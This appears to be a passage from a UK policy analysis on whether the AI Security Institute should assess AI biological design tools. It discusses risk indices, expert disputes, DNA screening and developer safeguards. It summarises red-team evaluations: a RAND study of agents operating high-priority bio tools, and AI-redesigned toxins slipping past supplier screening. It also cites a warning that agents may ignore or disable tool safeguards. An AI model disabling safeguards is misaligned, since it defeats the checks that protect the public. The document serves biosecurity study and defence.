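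CLTR's main proposal would place no duty on the scientists who build the tools, because officials would read published papers and consult experts. The main burden would be on government staff time. Concern about burdens is therefore a poor reason to reject the proposal, though it is a good reason to be careful with licensing or compulsory safeguards.

Responsibility for the risk is also divided among departments. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability in frontier models that would trigger action. Narayan replied that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence between them managed the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and defined the thresholds for harm. DSIT promoted responsible AI innovation and did not set thresholds for risks that belonged to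 other departments. AISI's role was to research capabilities, advise on technical remedies and give those departments evidence.

This makes some sense, since officials who work on weapons and terrorism know more about attackers than a science department does. But it left AISI with the technical knowledge and other departments deciding what counts as too dangerous. Narayan did not say whether any of them had set a threshold, and did not name a department that would commission a regular assessment of biological tools.

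Existing regulators do not obviously fill the gap. That same month, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI's findings would inform the regulators that already oversee AI in their sectors. The government's network of engineering biology regulators has 12 members, including the Food Standards Agency, the medicines regulator and the Health and Safety Executive. They oversee products, workplaces, the environment and personal data, but none has an obvious duty to decide whether a research group should release a protein design model.

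AISI's transfer to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 may help. The Cabinet Office is one of the four departments Narayan named, and it already had a unit coordinating biological security across government. The same reorganisation also removed DSIT, which had led the government's work on responsible innovation in biology and had run the advisory panel that Rose sat on.

### Plans for legislation

The UK government made its strongest statement on the subject in its July 2026 progress report, warning that technology was developing faster than policy could adapt and that this was creating gaps in oversight and regulation. It also set out two plans for the following 12 months that directly concern AI and biology.

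The government promised a second edition of AISI's trends report, to "further assess the capabilities of frontier AI models in biology" and to inform policy on the convergence of AI and biology. This would give the public a regular assessment like the one Rose described to the Lords, but of frontier models. AISI does not appear to have published it yet. The new edition could also cover specialised tools, particularly after the October research, but the government's description does not require this.

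The government's other plan was to "scope options to legislate", including to reduce the dual-use risks of "AI-enabled biological capabilities" in a proportionate way. This went further than its position in 2025, when it mentioned only developing policy solutions. Scoping options means working out what a law might do, which is a much earlier step than introducing a bill, and the government added the usual condition that it would act when parliamentary time allowed. The phrase "AI-enabled biological capabilities" could refer to specialised tools, to chatbots trained on a lot of biology, or to both. If it covers specialised tools, officials will need the kind of assessment that CLTR proposed before they can draft a narrow law.

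The Starmer government published the plan on 14 July and left office later in 2026. Its successor may or may not continue the work. The new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might be quicker, but Elle Smith reported that the power is aimed at AI companies, and universities build most biological tools.

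## Where supporters and doubters disagree, and the evidence

### Whether the tools are dangerous enough to need an official assessor

An official assessment is worth having only if some specialised tools could make a biological attack easier or more harmful. CLTR's main evidence that they could is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which it published with the research organisation RAND Europe in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) explains the method in a set of webinar slides, *Global Risk Index*. The assessors divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and selected 57 of the most advanced. They then scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities, its maturity and its availability, so the ratings reflect both what a tool does and whether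 people can obtain it and make it work.

According to RAND's project page *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, assessors rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber".

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

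The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that 61.5% of the highest-rated tools, or 8 of the 13, are fully open source.

The 23% applies only to tools the assessors picked for being advanced, and the share among all 1,131 tools is probably much lower. A Red rating describes what a tool might help someone do, not how likely anyone is to do it. CLTR had called for this kind of assessment before it helped carry one out, so the Index is not an independent check on its views.

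At the end of 2024, sceptics argued that nobody had shown the danger to be real. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published evidence and concluded that neither chatbots nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. They knew of no one who had caused real harm with a biological tool. Even AlphaFold's predicted structures were less useful for drug design than structures measured in the laboratory. Data for training such models were expensive and scattered, so progress would probably be slower than in other areas of AI. An attacker would still need laboratory skill, materials and organisation, which in their view confined the threat mostly to states and other sophisticated groups.

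The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of American scientists, assessed three tasks separately. AI tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, but the harm from these would probably stay local. The tools might predict a few specific features that make an existing pathogen more dangerous, although a lack of data limited how well they did this. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. The committee also found that AI did not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical organism.

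Neither work argues against assessing the tools. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers and governments to pay more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a whole, and they called it irresponsible to dismiss the risk. The National Academies recommended that the US Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, AISI's American counterpart, continuously monitor new data and capabilities. Under this "if-then" strategy, officials would decide in advance which developments should trigger a closer look. For example, if someone assembled a dataset linking viral sequences to disease severity, officials would check whether models could now predict severity. This recommendation resembles CLTR's proposal for the UK but puts more emphasis on data as an early warning.

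Research published since then has weakened the committee's most reassuring finding. In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which an AI model designed complete viruses that worked in the laboratory. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that these viruses infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to known ones, and that the model's training data left out viruses that infect plants or animals. It is debatable whether this counts as design from scratch. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that scientists would need more experiments to learn whether the method works as well for other groups of viruses.

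Jason Kaelber, a bioengineering researcher who also studies how viruses jump between species, takes a position between the two camps. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), Kaelber argues that AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people change certain properties of existing viruses. Reliability has changed the most. In 2022, perhaps one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked, and one person could make little progress in a year. By 2025, about half worked, so a small team could achieve something useful at low cost. Kaelber still thinks the tools cannot invent a wholly new virus, and that anyone who wanted to make one would need access to vital parts of the biological supply chain.

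Claus Wilke, who has used computers to design viruses, is more sceptical. In a 2026 essay, which Belshaw quotes in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Wilke accepts that somebody may one day do some harm with an AI-designed agent, but he does not expect an attack that kills millions for at least a few decades. Sandbrink worried that design tools could loosen the trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads. Wilke argues that nobody has done the basic science needed to get round that trade-off, and that the experiments would still be necessary even with AI.

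Wilke's argument is a good reason to doubt the worst scenarios, but ministers do not need to believe in those scenarios to want an assessment. Governments also prepare for attacks that would kill hundreds of people, and Wilke concedes that harm on that scale is possible. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers do not know whether the first signs of an ability to design viruses would be followed by full capability within months or much later. That uncertainty is a reason to assess the tools regularly rather than once.

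There is still little public evidence of misuse. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that five users had hidden their countries while asking its Claude models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they meant harm. The evidence is therefore strong enough to justify a review of published work, which costs little and restricts nobody, but it supports licensing or bans much less strongly.

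### Whether a review of published work is enough

The Index resolved one practical doubt about CLTR's proposal, whether anyone could survey such a large and scattered field. The assessors covered more than a thousand tools without building a test for each, and produced a list short enough for a government to act on.

Zakaria also calls for urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools on the list. This follows the order CLTR proposed in 2024, when it said any testing should come after a broad review. But CLTR was unsure at the time whether such tests would ever be advisable, so calling for urgent testing goes well beyond its first position.

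A score based on published work can miss abilities that nobody has looked for. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft ran design tools to test the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders, and found that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could pass it. A reviewer could have suspected the problem from earlier papers, but would not have known how serious it was or which products it affected.

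A score also cannot show how well a tool performs for someone other than its developers, or whether its designs would work as physical molecules. Whether a capability is worrying may also depend on the setting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats risk as depending on access and biological function as well as capability. Scores also go out of date. Most of the 57 leading tools had appeared in the 18 months before the assessors did their research, and RAND describes existing assessments of the field as "mostly static and descriptive".

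Tests can also mislead if they lack a proper comparison group. Peppin and colleagues describe an early study in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but the study had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND later ran a study of 45 people that included such a group, and the teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans. AISI has since found a clear benefit from newer models, but a test of a biological tool would still need to compare it with the older software and published data that an attacker could use anyway.

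CLTR also worried that testers might create the hazard they were looking for. Testers can reduce this risk by using harmless stand-ins, working only on computers and keeping their questions private. The National Academies suggested that testers could examine tools in a "sandbox", an isolated environment. Such tests can show that a tool runs and produces plausible output, but not whether a dangerous design would work. The final laboratory step needed to find that out may remain too risky to justify.

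Some also argue that governments have done enough assessment and should start reducing the risks. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) write in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* that researchers have done significant work on evaluating both kinds of model, while practical steps to reduce the risk remain underdeveloped. It is hard to dispute that the practical steps are underdeveloped, but Epoch AI's survey found that only a few models have been evaluated this thoroughly, and most of those are language models. Ministers who want to fund remedies still have to choose which tools need them first.

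### Whether testing general-purpose models already covers the risk

AISI could reasonably argue that it is already testing the most important route to misuse. Few novices can run a specialist tool unaided, so if they need an AI agent to use one, testers can measure the danger by giving an agent some tools and observing what it does. Scientists are also moving towards working through agents. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of CLTR says that people will soon send their biology questions to agents, which will use a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language.

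RAND has run the most relevant experiment. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven frontier models. The agents, which could search the web, first answered 61 questions about which tool to use, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended form. Just over half the questions described only a function, such as generating a protein structure, and many of the models answered about 80% of these correctly. The rest described a design goal that carried some risk, and every model did worse on them.

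The agents then had to operate two tools the Index had marked as high priority. One predicts how viruses may change to escape immunity, and the other designs proteins. The agents could run both, but most did not succeed every time. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help, which suggests a lack of biological knowledge was not the main obstacle.

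Agents have probably improved a good deal at this kind of work. Lee and colleagues note that when OpenAI tested its models on a task using AlphaFold in 2024, the best succeeded 10% of the time and the others never did. The tasks differed, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. RAND's study took place entirely on computers, and the researchers did not check whether any of the designed proteins would work. It is good evidence that agents can help a non-specialist start using these tools, but it does not show that a novice could go on to make a weapon.

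Models with private weights often refused the riskier requests, or a separate filter blocked them. This supports AISI's decision to work closely with the large developers. But refusals do not stop a person who switches to an openly released model with weaker protections, or a specialist who can run the biological tool directly. Kaelber similarly argues that slowing down frontier models or strengthening their safeguards would do less against biological threats than against cyber-attacks, because chatbots are not the most important tools for biological design.

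The Frontier Model Forum warned in a July 2026 brief that combining AI agents with biological tools may create capabilities that testers would miss if they examined either one alone, so it wants evaluations to cover both together. It also doubts that safeguards inside individual tools will be enough, since agents may ignore or disable them. The Forum's member companies have an interest in sharing responsibility for this risk with others, but the brief assigns them much of the work. However, it says they are not in a position to monitor the wider field of biological tools, so someone else would have to.

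An agent can become more dangerous if a university releases a better tool, even when the agent itself hasn't changed. AISI would need to know about the new tool to include it in a test. Lee and colleagues relied on this kind of information in RAND's own study, taking their multiple-choice options from a private version of the Global Risk Index and choosing both case studies from its high-priority list. Testing general-purpose models covers an important part of the risk, but AISI can do it well only with an up-to-date survey of the specialised tools.

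### Whether AISI is the right body

People who accept the need for an assessment may want someone other than the Institute to do it. RAND is already building a possible alternative, the Risk Index Observatory, which will update the Index continuously. Software will search the web for new tools, and a language model will sort their technical descriptions so that experts can review the most important ones. RAND plans to publish summaries on a public website and give trusted governments more detailed assessments. Developers will get a calculator that estimates their model's risk and suggests voluntary safeguards, although RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate.

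This kind of observatory suits a field spread across 76 countries. It could save each government from reading the same papers, and university groups may be more willing to talk to researchers than to a state security body. But RAND cannot decide how much risk the UK should accept, and its priorities may not match those of British ministers. Its confidential assessments will also be of little use to a government without experts who can question them. AISI has such experts and already advises the departments responsible for biological risks. It may be most efficient for RAND to survey the field and for AISI to check the results, test a few priority tools and advise ministers what to do about them. This would meet most of CLTR's aims without AISI doing the whole review.

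Developers could also reduce the risk themselves. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, a report by Carter and Wheeler for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), draws on interviews with more than 20 experts and recommends two kinds of protection. Developers can build safeguards into a tool, for example by leaving data on viruses and toxins out of its training or by blocking risky requests. They can also restrict access to people with a legitimate purpose. Developers know their own tools best, and they can act before release, when safeguards are most effective.

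According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Google DeepMind restricts its protein design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers, but a university group may lack the money or staff to vet users. Managed access also depends on somebody judging which tools are risky. A framework from NTI includes risk levels, tiered access and ways to verify that users are legitimate. If every developer sets its own risk levels, two similar tools could have very different protections. A regular assessment by AISI would give developers a common reference point.

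Many biosecurity specialists would put DNA synthesis screening first. A digital design cannot infect anyone until someone makes it, and the National Academies call screening an important checkpoint for people who order DNA from commercial suppliers. Screening also catches dangerous orders that involved no AI, and there are far fewer DNA suppliers than users of biological tools. The Lords committee took this approach in 2025.

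The United States has gone furthest in this direction. On 5 November 2026 the White House published a policy requiring recipients of federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check the customer and the sequence. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the people who develop design tools. The Belfer Center at Harvard has warned that attackers can exploit weak suppliers where the rules do not bind every company. In the UK, screening guidance is still voluntary.

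Screening also has to keep up with the design tools. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs that their makers had recently updated to recognise AI-redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected even short fragments of the altered sequences, exceeding the US framework's standard, and the other two improved after further upgrades. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other methods, because programs that compare orders with known sequences may struggle as AI designs become less like anything in nature.

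This weakness gives AISI a role even if ministers make screening their main defence. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends safeguards at several stages, so that others remain if one fails. Suppliers updated their software in 2025 because Microsoft's researchers happened to investigate the problem and warned them. A body that followed advances in design tools could give suppliers such warnings routinely, and could tell the government when screening alone was no longer enough.
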